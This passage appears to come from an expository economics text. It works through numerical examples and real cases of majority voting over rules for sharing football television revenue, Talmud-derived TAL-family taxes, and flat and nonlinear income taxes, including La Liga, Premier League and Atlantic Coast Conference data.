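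The two economists also give an example in which the audiences aren't lopsided. In a league of five clubs, 5 million people watch club 1 host club 2; 4 million watch club 2 host club 1; 3 million watch club 3 host club 1; and 3 million watch club 4 host club 3. Nobody watches the other games, so m is 3 million.

| Club | Home audience | Away audience | Amount | Change if x rises by 0.3 and y falls by 0.1 |
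|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 + 2x + 4y | +0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 + x + 2y | +0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 − 3y | +0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 − 3x − 3y | −0.6 |

Three of the five clubs gain from this change whatever the weights were before, so every rule loses to another.

There is no cycle here, however. Club 3 always gets 3 million, so a majority must include both club 1 and club 2. Both want x + 2y to be as large as possible, so each successful proposal raises it, and the clubs never return to an earlier rule. The weights keep moving, and club 5 eventually has to pay ever larger sums to the others.

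Limiting the weights solves this problem. If x and y must both lie between 0 and ½, x + 2y is largest under the equal-split rule. Clubs 1 and 2 then oppose any change and club 3 is indifferent, so no other rule beats equal-split. No other rule beats the uniform rule either, because any move away from it costs club 5 money and cannot help clubs 3 or 4.

Limits do not always help, because the family also has a second dimension. Take a league of three clubs in which 4 million people watch club 1 host club 2, 1 million watch club 2 host club 3 and 1 million watch club 3 host club 1. With x and y still between 0 and ½, the clubs can go round in a circle:

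| Rule | Club 1 | Club 2 | Club 3 | Who prefers it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (x = 0, y = 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Equal-split (x = ½, y = ½) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Clubs 1 and 2 |
| Home advantage only (x = ½, y = 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Clubs 1 and 3 |
| Uniform (x = 0, y = 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | Clubs 2 and 3 |

No other pair of weights wins. If x is above its lower limit, clubs 2 and 3 gain from reducing it. If y is above its lower limit, clubs 1 and 3 gain from reducing it. If both are at their lower limits, clubs 1 and 2 gain from raising both by the same amount. As in the triangle of redistribution rules, narrower limits do not stop the cycle as long as both weights can vary, and only a unanimity requirement would.

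A majority winner exists if the clubs vote only on how to divide each match's money between the two clubs that played. The options range from everything for the home club to everything for the away club, and all of them are mixtures of those two rules. Clubs with larger audiences at home than away want the largest possible home share, and clubs with larger audiences away want the smallest. Distinguishing home from away matches therefore does not cause cycles by itself, but cycles become possible when the clubs also vote on how much to give clubs that did not play.

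### What equal treatment adds

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero get a positive result by replacing anonymity with equal treatment of equals. In their model, two clubs are equals if they draw the same audiences at home and away against every other club. The audiences of the matches between the two do not matter. If the only match anyone watches is club 1 against club 2, neither draws any viewers against anyone else, so they must receive the same amount even though one of them was at home. This forces x and y to be equal. If a is the total audience of a club's matches, the club then gets

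m + x(a − 2m).

The mean of these total audiences is 2m, so this is a family of mixtures with the mean audience as the cut-off. The weight on the uniform or concede-and-divide rule can also be negative.

Equal treatment is a stronger requirement than it sounds, because it prevents a league from rewarding clubs for hosting matches. A weaker version counts two clubs as equals only if their two matches against each other also draw the same audience. If people watch only one of the two matches between clubs 1 and 2, the clubs are not equals under this version, and the host of that match could receive more.

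With a single weight, the preferences are single-crossing and the threshold argument applies. Clubs with below-average audiences want the lowest permitted x, and those with above-average audiences want the highest. In the league with the cycle, the clubs' audiences are 5, 5 and 2 million, with a mean of 4 million, so clubs 1 and 2 choose the highest x.

As with flat taxes, a winner is guaranteed only if the weight has limits. In the original three-club league, clubs 2 and 3 have below-average audiences and always want a lower x. At x = −1 the three clubs get 0.46, 2.06 and 2.40 million, and at x = −2 club 1 has to pay 0.72 million to the others. Without a lower limit, clubs 2 and 3 would always vote to reduce x further, so no value of x could win.

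The position of the limits matters as much as their existence. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero discuss two principles that could set them:

- A rule should never leave any club with a negative amount. In a league of three, this allows values of x from −1 to ½, and clubs 2 and 3 choose −1. Under this rule, the money from each match goes to the club that did not play in it.
- No club should receive more than the total audience of its own matches. This allows values from ½ (equal-split) to 2 (concede-and-divide), and clubs 2 and 3 choose equal-split.

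Both principles seem mild and guarantee a majority winner, but one of the winners is a rule that no league would seriously consider.

### Spanish football in 2016–17

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero calculate what the 20 clubs of La Liga, Spain's top football division, would have received in the 2016–17 season under equal-split and concede-and-divide. The league paid the clubs about €1,247 million. Six clubs had audiences above the season mean of 17.8 million viewers: Real Madrid, Barcelona, Atlético de Madrid, Betis, Sevilla and Real Sociedad. The other 14 were below it, so they would have voted for the lowest permitted x, which gives the most equal rule on offer if x cannot be negative.

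| | Real Madrid | Barcelona | Betis | Alavés |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience (millions) | 43.6 | 40.0 | 20.5 | 10.7 |
| Actual payment (€ million) | 140.1 | 146.2 | 49.2 | 39.3 |
| Uniform | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Equal-split | 152.3 | 139.9 | 71.7 | 37.4 |
| Concede-and-divide | 252.3 | 226.0 | 82.2 | 9.7 |

If the clubs could choose any mixture of the uniform and concede-and-divide rules, each would get €62.3 million. Real Madrid, with the largest audience, would receive less than half of its actual payment, and Alavés, with the smallest, would receive €23 million more than it did. If the clubs could choose only from the range between equal-split and concede-and-divide, equal-split would win, and both clubs would get roughly what the league paid them. If the only limit were that no rule could give a club a negative amount, the majority would choose a rule that gives Real Madrid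 €52.3 million and Alavés €65.1 million.

A royal decree of 2015, not a majority vote of the clubs, set the formula for the actual payments, so their similarity to equal-split is not evidence for the model. The decree shares half of the money equally, a quarter by sporting results over the last five seasons and a twelfth by ticket sales. Only the remaining sixth depends on broadcasting, and La Liga does not publish how it calculates that part.

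The actual payments also did not always follow audiences. Fourteen clubs had below-average audiences and 14 would have gained from equal shares, but the two groups were not the same. Betis and Real Sociedad would have gained despite their large audiences. Athletic Bilbao and Valencia would have lost, because they received more than the equal share of €62.3 million with below-average audiences. In the following season, Betis had the third-largest audience but received €52.9 million, while equal-split would have given it €94.2 million. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero conjecture that the league gave less credit for viewers of free-to-air television, which carried most of Betis's matches, than for viewers of subscription channels.

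### The Premier League's votes

The Premier League's clubs vote on the formula for sharing television money. Until 2019 they shared all overseas television money equally, at about £39 million a year each in the 2016–19 contracts. The six biggest clubs argued that overseas viewers mostly wanted to watch them. In October 2017 the league's executive chairman, Richard Scudamore, proposed dividing 35 per cent of the overseas money by final league position, The National reported. According to SportBusiness, this would have cut each club's guaranteed amount to £25 million, leaving the bottom club up to £14 million worse off.

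The proposal mixes two rules, equal shares and payment by league position, so the straight-line argument applies if the clubs know where they will finish. Unlike audiences, league positions cannot be concentrated in a few clubs. If each place in the table is worth the same extra amount, the mean payment falls exactly between tenth and eleventh place. With a fixed sum to share, any change in the mixture therefore benefits ten clubs and hurts the other ten, so every mixture is a majority winner.

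The sum was not fixed, however. Price of Football's *New TV Distribution Rules*, a blog post, explains that relegated clubs and the lower divisions receive a percentage of whatever the Premier League shares equally. Sharing less of the money equally would have cost them about £48 million, and 12 Premier League clubs would have gained. Twelve votes are a simple majority, but the league requires 14.

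Even those 12 votes were not secure. Inside World Football's *Premier League clubs scrap plans to break parity* named only Everton, West Ham and Leicester as possible supporters besides the big six, nine clubs in all. Clubs vote before they know where they will finish, and a club that fears relegation may value a guaranteed payment more than a chance of a larger one. The meeting ended without a vote. The voters were also about to change. SportBusiness noted that two or three of the clubs opposed to the plan faced relegation, and the promoted clubs would get their votes.

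In June 2018 the clubs agreed to keep sharing the existing level of overseas money equally but to divide any increase by league position. The Premier League's *Clubs agree new share of international TV revenue* reports that the best-paid club may not receive more than 1.8 times as much central revenue as the worst-paid. The ratio was 1.6 in 2017–18.

Price of Football calculated how each formula would divide an extra £100 million from overseas. Under the old formula, £27 million would have gone to clubs outside the Premier League and £3.65 million to each of the 20 members. Under the new formula, the members keep all of it, and 14 of them receive more than they would have under the old one. The change needed 14 votes and passed.

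The result is therefore consistent with clubs voting in their own interest, but not with the model's assumption of a fixed sum, because the 14 clubs gained partly at the expense of six fellow members and partly at the expense of clubs that had no vote. Changing the formula also took a proposal that protected everyone's existing income. Consistent with the theory, the high threshold kept the old formula in place in 2017, although 12 clubs stood to gain from changing it. The league's threshold of 14 votes out of 20, or 70 per cent, is just above the two thirds that Greenberg's theorem requires for formulas with two free numbers.

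The model also takes the pot of money as given, but clubs dispute what should go into it. *Premier League targets £750m commercial pot as big six resist rights pooling* (Brown, 2026) describes a plan for the league to sell more advertising collectively, particularly on the electronic boards around the pitch. The league already shares its central commercial income equally, and each club received £7.9 million in 2024–25. Clubs that can sell advertising for more than an equal share have a reason to keep it out of the pot, whatever formula the other clubs would vote for.

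### Greece and an American college league

The board of Greece's Super League voted in October 2026 on a study of how to sell and share television rights collectively. Its president, Yiannis Alafouzos, proposed leaving each club's commercial appeal out of the first stage. According to NewsBeast's *Super League* (2026), 11 clubs voted in favour and three against, while the national football federation cast a blank vote. Madata.GR's *Πέρασε η πρόταση Αλαφούζου στη Super League* (2026) describes the aim as a more competitive championship with more money for clubs, especially the smaller ones.

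If the size of their following alone determined how clubs voted, the four most popular, Olympiacos, Panathinaikos, AEK and PAOK, would have opposed the proposal and the other ten would have supported it. Olympiacos and PAOK did vote against it, but so did Kalamata, a small club, and Panathinaikos and AEK voted in favour. The model predicts 11 of the 14 votes correctly. The clubs were voting only on the terms of a study, however, and may vote differently on an actual formula with amounts attached.

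In the Atlantic Coast Conference, a league of American university teams, the most popular members obtained a less equal formula through lawsuits. CBS Sports reports that Florida State sued the conference in December 2023 and Clemson followed in March 2024, both objecting to the cost of leaving. The conference had previously split its television money evenly. In the settlement of March 2025, it agreed to share 40 per cent evenly among its 14 longstanding members and 60 per cent according to ratings over the past five years. Rivals cites Clemson's estimate that the most-watched teams could gain up to $120 million over six years.

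The new formula is a mixture much like those in the model, but a majority of schools with below-average ratings would have had no selfish reason to vote for it. WUSF (2025) reported that the conference's board of university presidents and chancellors approved it to end the lawsuits.

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero help to explain why the uniform rule, which splits revenue evenly among clubs, is vulnerable to such pressure. They assume that clubs that break away keep the audiences of the matches they play against each other. In the five-club league, clubs 1 and 2 draw 9 million viewers in their two matches together but receive only 6 million under the uniform rule, so they would do better on their own. The equal-split rule gives them 10.5 million, and Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero prove that no group of clubs in any league can gain by leaving under this rule.

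## Tax and claims rules with kinks

When clubs vote on a single weight, each club's amount moves in one direction as the weight rises, so the majority pushes the weight to one of its limits. The TAL-family of two-bracket taxes also has a single adjustable number, but a person's tax can fall, rise and fall again as that number increases. A majority vote still has a winner for any list of incomes, and the winner can lie between the limits. TAL is short for Talmud, because the taxes come from an ancient Talmudic rule for dividing an estate that cannot cover its debts.

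### From an estate to a tax

The Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and commentary, discusses a man who dies owing his three wives 100, 200 and 300. If he leaves 100, each wife gets a third of it. If he leaves 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, and if he leaves 300, they get 50, 100 and 150. The first division is equal, the last is proportional to the debts, and the middle one is neither. According to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026), these divisions puzzled scholars for nearly two thousand years, until Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found an explanation in 1985.

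Their explanation uses another Talmudic case, in which two people claim the same garment. Each concedes whatever part they do not claim, and they split the rest equally. When the man leaves 200, the first two wives get 125 between them. The first claims only 100 of this, so she concedes 25 to the second, who claims it all. Splitting the other 100 equally gives the first wife 50 and the second 75. The same calculation gives the shares of any two wives in all three divisions.

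If the estate is at most half of the total claims, everyone gets the same amount, up to half of their claim. If it is larger, everyone loses the same amount, up to half of their claim.

The TAL-family replaces one half with a number t between 0 and 1. Moreno-Ternero and Villar (2006), in *On the Relative Equitability of a Family of Taxation Rules*, apply it to taxes. Incomes take the place of claims and the government's revenue target takes the place of the estate, so people pay what creditors would receive. If the target is T and total income is Y, someone who earns y pays

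- the smaller of ty and λ, if T is at most tY
- the larger of ty and y − μ, if T is at least tY.

In the first case λ caps each person's tax, and in the second μ caps what each person keeps. The government sets the cap so that the tax raises exactly T. Income is therefore taxed at rate t up to some point, and above that point at 0 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

At t = 0 this is the levelling tax, which only caps what people keep. At t = 1 it is the head tax, which takes the same amount from everyone, or the whole income of anyone who earns less than that amount. If t equals T/Y, everyone pays the same percentage of income. Moreno-Ternero and Villar prove that the taxes in the family can always be ranked by how equal they leave after-tax incomes, with a lower t leaving incomes more equal.

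Additivity rules out brackets, so the case for this family has to rest on other principles, and Moreno-Ternero mentions two. Scale invariance requires that if all incomes and the revenue target double, so does everyone's tax. Consistency requires that if some people pay their tax and leave, applying the rule to the rest leaves their taxes unchanged. The flat tax also satisfies both principles but is outside the family, so they are not enough to justify limiting the vote to it.

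### A tax that falls, rises and falls

Suppose three people earn 2, 4 and 12, and the government needs 9 of the total of 18:

| t | Lowest earner pays | Middle earner pays | Top earner pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (levelling tax) | 0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 (same as a flat 50% tax) | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 (head tax) | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

When t is between 0 and 0.1, the two higher earners keep equal amounts after tax. Raising t makes the lowest earner pay more, and the other two share the saving. Between 0.1 and 0.9, the middle earner's tax rises with t and equals 4t. Above 0.9, the two higher earners pay equal amounts, and they again share the saving as the lowest earner pays more.

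The last sloping stretch falls, though Moreno-Ternero's 2010 working paper describes it as rising. *A strategic approach to bankruptcy problems based on the TAL family* (Bouwhuis, Borm and Hendrickx, 2024) derives the exact formula for any number of people. As t rises, a person's amount first falls or stays level, then rises, and then falls or stays level again. The lowest earner's amount never falls, and the highest earner's never rises.

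The middle earner's preferences have two peaks, at 0.1 and at 1. No ordering of the taxes makes everyone's preferences single-peaked, because among the taxes with t = 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the top earner ranks 0.5 last, the middle earner ranks 0.9 last and the lowest earner ranks 1 last.

### Why the vote still has a winner

They are single-crossing, however, with voters in order of income. To see why, take two taxes that raise the same revenue, one with a lower t than the other. Start at an income of zero, where both taxes are zero, and follow the gap between them (the low-t tax minus the high-t tax) as income rises. At first the gap becomes negative, because the low-t tax has the lower rate. What happens next depends on the top rates:

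- If both top rates are 0, the low-t tax must have a cap at least as high as the other, or it would raise less. The high-t tax therefore reaches its cap first, and the low-t tax catches up.
- If both top rates are 100 per cent, the low-t tax must let people keep no more than the other does, or it would raise less. It therefore reaches its top bracket first and again catches up.
- If the low-t tax has a top rate of 100 per cent and the high-t tax has one of 0, the gap starts to grow as soon as either tax reaches its top bracket.

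No other combination is possible. Once the gap starts to grow, it never shrinks again, so it can change from negative to positive only once. People with incomes below the level where it changes sign pay less under the low-t tax, and people above that level pay less under the high-t tax. Moreno-Ternero's proof distinguishes the same three cases.

The median earner's favourite tax, t = 0.1 in the example, therefore wins. The lowest and middle earners prefer it to any higher t, and the middle and top earners prefer it to any lower one.

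A winner in this family can still lose to other bracket taxes, because voting over all bracket taxes has no equilibrium. A tax of 5 per cent on the first 2 units of income, 25 per cent on the next 2 and 96.25 per cent on the rest also raises 9. The three people pay 0.1, 0.6 and 8.3, so the lowest and top earners prefer this tax to the one with t = 0.1.

### Which tax wins

The winning t follows from a short calculation. Cap every income at the median, so that 2, 4 and 12 become 2, 4 and 4. The capped incomes add up to K = 10, and the excess that the cap removes is X = 8. With an odd number of people and a median income below the mean, the winner is

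t = (T − X)/K if T is at least X, and t = 0 otherwise.

The formula comes from finding the best t for the middle earner. If t is too low, the cap on what people keep applies to the middle earner as well as the top earner. If t is too high, the top earner keeps more than the middle earner, who pays for part of the difference. The best t is therefore the highest one at which the two keep the same amount. Everyone then keeps a fraction 1 − t of their income up to the median and nothing above it, so people keep (1 − t)K in total. Setting this equal to Y − T gives the formula.

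With a revenue target of 9, the winning t is (9 − 8)/10 = 0.1, as the table suggests. With a target of 12 it is 0.4, and the three people pay 0.8, 1.6 and 9.6. With a target of 8 or less, the levelling tax wins and the top earner pays everything. (The 2010 working paper adds where it should subtract in calculating X, which would give 16 here instead of 8.)

The result differs from that of votes on mixtures of two rules, where the winner is always one of the two rules unless every mixture wins. But it is not moderate, because whenever this formula gives the winner, the tax takes 100 per cent of income above the median or some higher level. Everyone who earns more than that level ends up with the same after-tax income.

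Moreno-Ternero also considers two political parties that compete for office by proposing taxes from this family. If they care only about winning, both propose the median earner's favourite tax, and each wins with probability one half. If one of them proposed a different tax instead, it would certainly lose.

### When creditors choose

Creditors want to receive more, while taxpayers want to pay less, so the same figures give a different winner for claims than for taxes. If the claims are 2, 4 and 12 and the estate is 9, the middle creditor gets the most, 3.6, at t = 0.9. The creditor with the smallest claim also prefers 0.9 to any lower t, and the creditor with the largest claim also prefers it to any higher t, so 0.9 wins.

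Bouwhuis and colleagues study a different way to choose t, in which each creditor names a number between 0 and 1 and the average becomes t. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own number. With two creditors, every equilibrium gives the same division as the Talmud's rule, t = 0.5. It is always an equilibrium for the creditor with the smaller claim to name 1 and the creditor with the larger claim to name 0.

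With three creditors, the double peak makes the outcome less predictable under averaging than under voting. In one of their examples, the claims are 150, 300 and 450 and the estate is 600. The creditor with the smallest claim names t = 1 and the one with the largest names t = 0, so the middle creditor can only move the average between 1/3 and 2/3. The middle creditor gets 200 at both ends of this range and less in between, so both ends are equilibria. The creditors get 50, 200 and 350 at t = 1/3, and 100, 200 and 300 at t = 2/3. A majority vote would choose t = 0.8, giving them 120, 240 and 240.

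Creditors may also exaggerate their claims. Zumer and colleagues ask which rules lead creditors to claim exactly what they are owed when proving a true claim costs money and making a false one costs at least as much. With n creditors, t = 1/n works for the widest range of costs. It leads to truthful claims if each unit of a true claim costs at most 1/n to prove and each unit of a false claim costs at least 1 − 1/n. For three creditors this means t = 1/3, but they would have no selfish reason to vote for it. With claims of 2, 4 and 12 and an estate of 9, it would give the middle creditor only 1.33.

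### Steering the vote through the budget

As Moreno-Ternero found, any tax in the family can win if the government chooses the right revenue target. For the incomes 2, 4 and 12, the winners are:

| Revenue target | Share of total income | Winning t | Lowest earner pays | Middle earner pays | Top earner pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 9 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
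| 12 | 67% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| 13 | 72% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 17 | 94% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 11.6 |

Each t between 0 and 1 wins at a target of 8 + 10t. At a target of 18, the head tax wins only because the government takes everyone's whole income, which makes all the taxes in the family identical. The same would happen in any family of taxes, so the result is interesting only for targets below total income.

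Within that range, high values of t win only when the government takes most of what people earn. At more ordinary targets, the levelling tax usually wins. For example, if five people earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, the excess above the median of 30 is 80 out of a total of 200, so the levelling tax wins at any target up to 40 per cent of total income. Most governments collect less than that. Moreno-Ternero suggests that the result shows no bias for or against any tax in the family, but this holds only if all targets are equally realistic.

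Steering also raises the taxes of the people who would seem to benefit from it. Suppose the top earner wants a higher t and persuades the government to raise 12 instead of 9. The top earner's share of the revenue falls from 93 to 80 per cent, but their tax rises from 8.4 to 9.6. In the table, nobody's tax falls when the target rises. A lobby would therefore have reason to steer only if it gained from the spending itself or cared more about the form of the tax than about its members' money.

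A lobby that gains from the spending has different incentives below and above a target of 8. The top earner pays the whole cost of any increase in the budget up to 8, but beyond that pays 40 per cent of each extra unit, while the middle earner pays 40 per cent and the lowest earner 20 per cent.

### When most people earn more than the mean

The formula for the winning t requires a median income below the mean, which is true of most countries but can easily fail in a small group. The version Moreno-Ternero published in 2011 gives the condition for steering as most voters earning less than the mean. The two conditions are equivalent when the number of voters is odd.

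Suppose three people earn 4, 8 and 9, so two earn more than the mean of 7, and the government needs 12. The formula gives t = 0.55, and they pay 2.2, 4.4 and 5.4. The head tax takes 4 from each, which leaves the lowest earner with nothing, but the middle and top earners prefer it. It is the middle earner's favourite, so it wins. A winner still exists because single-crossing does not depend on how the median compares with the mean.

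Taxes with t between 0.25 and 0.5 can no longer win unless the government raises nothing or takes everything. At targets below 6, the formula holds and the winning t is less than 0.25. From 6 to 16 the head tax wins. At targets from 6 to 12, some other taxes with t of at least 0.5 also win because they take the same amounts as the head tax. Above 16 the formula applies again, and the winning t is above 0.75.

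A small change in the budget now has a large effect, and someone can gain by steering it. If the target is 5.9, the three people pay 0.98, 1.96 and 2.96. If it is 6.1, the head tax wins and each pays 2.03. The top earner saves almost 1 by getting the government to raise slightly more money, and the lowest earner's tax doubles.

### If high earners stop earning

The theorem also takes incomes as fixed, a limitation that Moreno-Ternero acknowledges. This matters a lot here because the top tax rate is 100 per cent. In a country with a million people at each of the incomes 2, 4 and 12, and a target of 9 for every three people, the winning tax lets a person who earns 12 keep 3.6, the same as if they earned 4. One person earning less would not noticeably change the budget.

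If all the high earners cut their incomes to 4, total income would fall from 18 to 10 for every three people, so no tax could raise 12 or 13, the targets at which t = 0.4 and t = 0.5 win with the original incomes. Two thirds of the voters would also earn more than the mean. If the target stayed at 9 and they voted again, the head tax would win, taking the lowest earners' entire income and leaving everyone else with 0.5 each.

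## Income taxes when people adjust how much they work

If a tax makes people work less, it reduces the total income to be divided, so voters have to weigh a larger share against a smaller total. In a vote on flat taxes with an equal grant, a majority winner still exists under a mild condition, but it is an intermediate rate rather than the extreme one that wins when incomes are fixed. Cycles return when voters can choose tax schedules of any shape.

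### A flat tax with an equal grant

Suppose the government takes a fraction t of every income and pays everyone the same grant, which is t times the mean income. People see t and the grant, then decide how much to work. Berliant and Boyer (2022), in *Politics and Income Taxes*, credit Romer (1975) and Roberts (1977) with the pioneering work on what a majority chooses in this model.

Suppose a country has a million people like Ana, who earns 10 when there is no tax, a million like Ben, who earns 20, and a million like Cleo, who earns 60. Economists use an elasticity, e, to measure how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes. If e is 0.25, people earn about 0.25 per cent less when the share of income they keep falls by 1 per cent.

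| Tax rate | Mean income | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 |
| 50% | 25.2 | 12.6 |
| 80% | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| 90% | 16.9 | 15.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The grant is largest at a rate of 80 per cent. Above that, a higher rate takes a larger share of every worker's earnings and also reduces the grant, so nobody votes for it. With fixed incomes, Ana and Ben would have chosen 100 per cent.

### Why the ranking by income matters

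Voters' preferences over t need not be single-peaked. Suppose a third of the voters are like Mia, who cannot work, a third are like Noor, who can earn 40 in a demanding job, and a third are like Otto, who earns 65 and would do his job for almost nothing. Noor's effort costs her as much as losing 18 units of money, so she quits when the tax leaves her less than 18 of her 40. The table shows what each person has, after subtracting the cost of Noor's effort:

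| Tax rate | Mia | Noor | Otto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 22 | 65 |
| 40% | 14 | 20 | 53 |
| 60% | 13 | 13 | 39 |
| 90% | 19.5 | 19.5 | 26 |

While Noor works, a higher rate hurts her because she earns more than the mean. Once she quits, she lives on the grant and wants the rate to rise. Among the rates of 0, 60 and 90 per cent, Mia ranks 0 last, Noor ranks 60 last and Otto ranks 90 last, so no ordering of the rates makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. Even so, Noor's favourite rate, 0, beats every other rate because she and Otto both vote for it.

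Roberts found the condition behind this result and called it hierarchical adherence. Brett and Weymark (2014), in *Citizen Candidates and Voting Over Incentive-Compatible Nonlinear Income Tax Schedules*, describe it as requiring that more skilled people never choose lower incomes than less skilled people, whatever tax they face. Mia, Noor and Otto meet this condition, since Noor's income may fall to Mia's level but never below it.

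The condition is enough because any tax increase can be split into many tiny steps. Each step changes everyone's grant by the same amount and costs each person the size of the step times their income at that point. Working slightly less in response adds nothing to the loss, because people who have already chosen their best hours are indifferent to a tiny change in them. If Otto earns at least as much as Noor at every rate along the way, he therefore loses at least as much as she does. So the supporters of the higher of two rates are always the lower earners. This is single-crossing, so the median earner's favourite rate wins.

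The condition can fail if people differ in their taste for work as well as in their pay. If well-paid people who value their free time cut their hours sharply at a tax rate of 50 per cent while worse-paid people work as much as before, the two groups may swap places in the income ranking, so no single ranking holds at every rate.

### The median earner's favourite rate

Consider a small increase Δ in the tax rate and its effects on somebody who earns y when the mean income is ȳ:

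- They pay yΔ more tax.
- The grant would rise by ȳΔ if nobody changed how much they worked.
- The share of income that people keep falls by the proportion Δ/(1 − t), so mean income falls by eȳΔ/(1 − t). The government loses t times this amount, and the grant falls by as much.

At the person's favourite rate these effects cancel out:

ȳ − y − eȳt/(1 − t) = 0.

Dividing by ȳ and rearranging gives

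t/(1 − t) = (1 − y/ȳ)/e.

The winning rate is the one for which y is the median income. If the median is 0.8 of the mean and e is 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, so t is 0.8/1.8, or about 44 per cent. In Ben's country, where the median is two thirds of the mean, the winning rate is 57 per cent. This rate lowers the mean income from 30 to 24.3 and funds a grant of 13.9.

| Elasticity e | Median is 0.9 of the mean | Median is 0.8 of the mean | Median is 0.7 of the mean |
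|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91% | 95% | 97% |
| 0.12 | 45% | 63% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| 0.40 | 20% | 33% | 43% |
| 1 | 9% | 17% | 23% |

As e approaches 0, the rate approaches 100 per cent, the result for fixed incomes. If the median earner earns more than the mean, the formula gives a negative rate, which is a wage subsidy funded by an equal charge on everyone. If the ballot excludes negative rates, a zero rate wins instead.

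The results in the table depend a lot on e, and economists disagree about its value. In *Political feasibility of French income tax reforms 2002–2019*, Boyer, Takhedmit and Vanborre (2026) cite a review of the research that puts the most credible estimates between 0.12 and 0.40, with 0.25 as a consensus value. They also cite a newer American estimate of about 1.2. For France, one estimate is only 0.02 for all taxpayers, but the figure for the top tenth is 0.31. The figure for the top tenth matters more here than that group's size suggests, because e measures the response of mean income, to which high earners contribute most.

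Boyer and colleagues' French data also give the other number in the formula, the ratio of median to mean income. In 2019 the median income of adults, excluding income from capital, was 21,697 euros and the mean was 25,508, a ratio of 0.85. With e at 0.25, the median earner's favourite flat tax is 37 per cent. The same calculation for 2002 gives 39 per cent.

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, used this model to explain why governments had grown. They argued that when poorer people gain the vote, the deciding voter is someone with a lower income, and that changes in productivity can raise the mean income relative to the deciding voter's. Both raise the winning tax rate. At an elasticity of 0.25, for example, the rate rises from 29 to 55 per cent if the deciding voter's income falls from 0.9 to 0.7 of the mean.

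### Schedules of any shape

Few countries have a flat income tax, and Berliant and Boyer point out that some schedule with varying rates can usually make people better off than a flat tax does without hurting anyone. Most research on such schedules builds on a 1971 model by the economist James Mirrlees, in which the tax can depend on income in any way. The government observes what people earn but not what they could earn, so anyone can avoid a heavy tax at one income by earning a different amount. This limits what a majority can take from others but does not prevent voting cycles.

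Suppose Ben chooses the schedule alone, with e at 0.25, but can't leave anyone worse off than a person who does no work and receives nothing. In the standard version of the model, the effort of earning an untaxed income is as bad for a person as losing a fifth of that income. Ana must therefore keep at least 2 of her 10, and Ben can have the other 8. Cleo's effort is as bad for her as losing 12, but she could earn as little as Ben does with almost no effort, so the schedule has to leave her 12 more than Ben to keep her from doing that.

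Ben earns 18 instead of 20, because half of anything extra he earned would have to go to Cleo. He cannot earn much less than that, since Ana would then find it worthwhile to match his income and collect his subsidy. In round numbers, Ben's favourite schedule leaves 2 for Ana, 37 for Ben and 49 for Cleo, out of a total income of 88. The schedule can tax all other incomes so heavily that nobody chooses them.

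This schedule is part of a majority cycle, although everybody earns the same in each row:

| Schedule | Ana keeps (earns 10) | Ben keeps (earns 18) | Cleo keeps (earns 60) | Who prefers it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's favourite | 2 | 37 | 49 | |
| Ben pays for the other two | 3 | 35 | 50 | Ana and Cleo |
| Cleo pays for the other two | 4 | 36 | 48 | Ana and Ben |
| Ben's favourite | 2 | 37 | 49 | Ben and Cleo |

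No one would choose to earn a different income under any of these schedules. The median earner's favourite schedule loses a majority vote for the same reason that any division of a fixed sum does.

### Voting only on somebody's favourite

Röell (2012) proposed restricting the vote to schedules that are some voter's favourite. This fits a model of politics in which citizens run for office and cannot commit to a policy before the election. Voters know that each candidate, if elected, would introduce his or her own favourite schedule, so they are choosing among those favourites.

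If Ana, Ben and Cleo each propose their favourite under the same safeguard, they get the following amounts after subtracting the cost of effort:

| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's favourite | 22.5 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| Ben's favourite | 0 | 34.6 | 37.0 |
| Cleo's favourite | 0 | 0.8 | 70.8 |

Ben and Cleo prefer Ben's proposal to Ana's. Only Cleo prefers her own proposal to Ben's, and Ana gets nothing under either of those two. Ben's proposal is therefore a majority winner. The schedule that beat it in the cycle, which leaves the three with 3, 35 and 50, is nobody's favourite, so nobody proposes it.

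Brett and Weymark extend Röell's result from a limited number of skill levels to a continuous range, without the safeguard. They assume that each extra unit of money is worth the same to everybody. Every candidate proposes a schedule with the same basic pattern. Among people more skilled than the candidate, tax bills rise with income in the way that raises the most revenue. Among the less skilled, tax bills fall as income rises, so the marginal tax rate (the tax on an extra unit of income) is negative. Ben's favourite also has this pattern, with Ana paying 8, Ben receiving 19 and Cleo paying 11.

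If simply joined, the two halves of the schedule would make people slightly more skilled than the candidate earn less than people slightly less skilled. No tax can do this, because more skilled people find any given income easier to earn. The schedule therefore has a kink at the candidate's income, where people with a range of skills all earn the same amount. As candidates become more skilled, this range moves up or stays where it is, so the proposals can be ordered by the candidate's skill. Brett and Weymark prove that everyone has single-peaked preferences along this order.

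Bohn and Stuart, in *Voting and Nonlinear Taxes in a Stylized Representative Democracy*, find that a candidate of median productivity also wins under more general conditions. The negative rates disappear if the government has to raise enough money for purposes other than redistribution.

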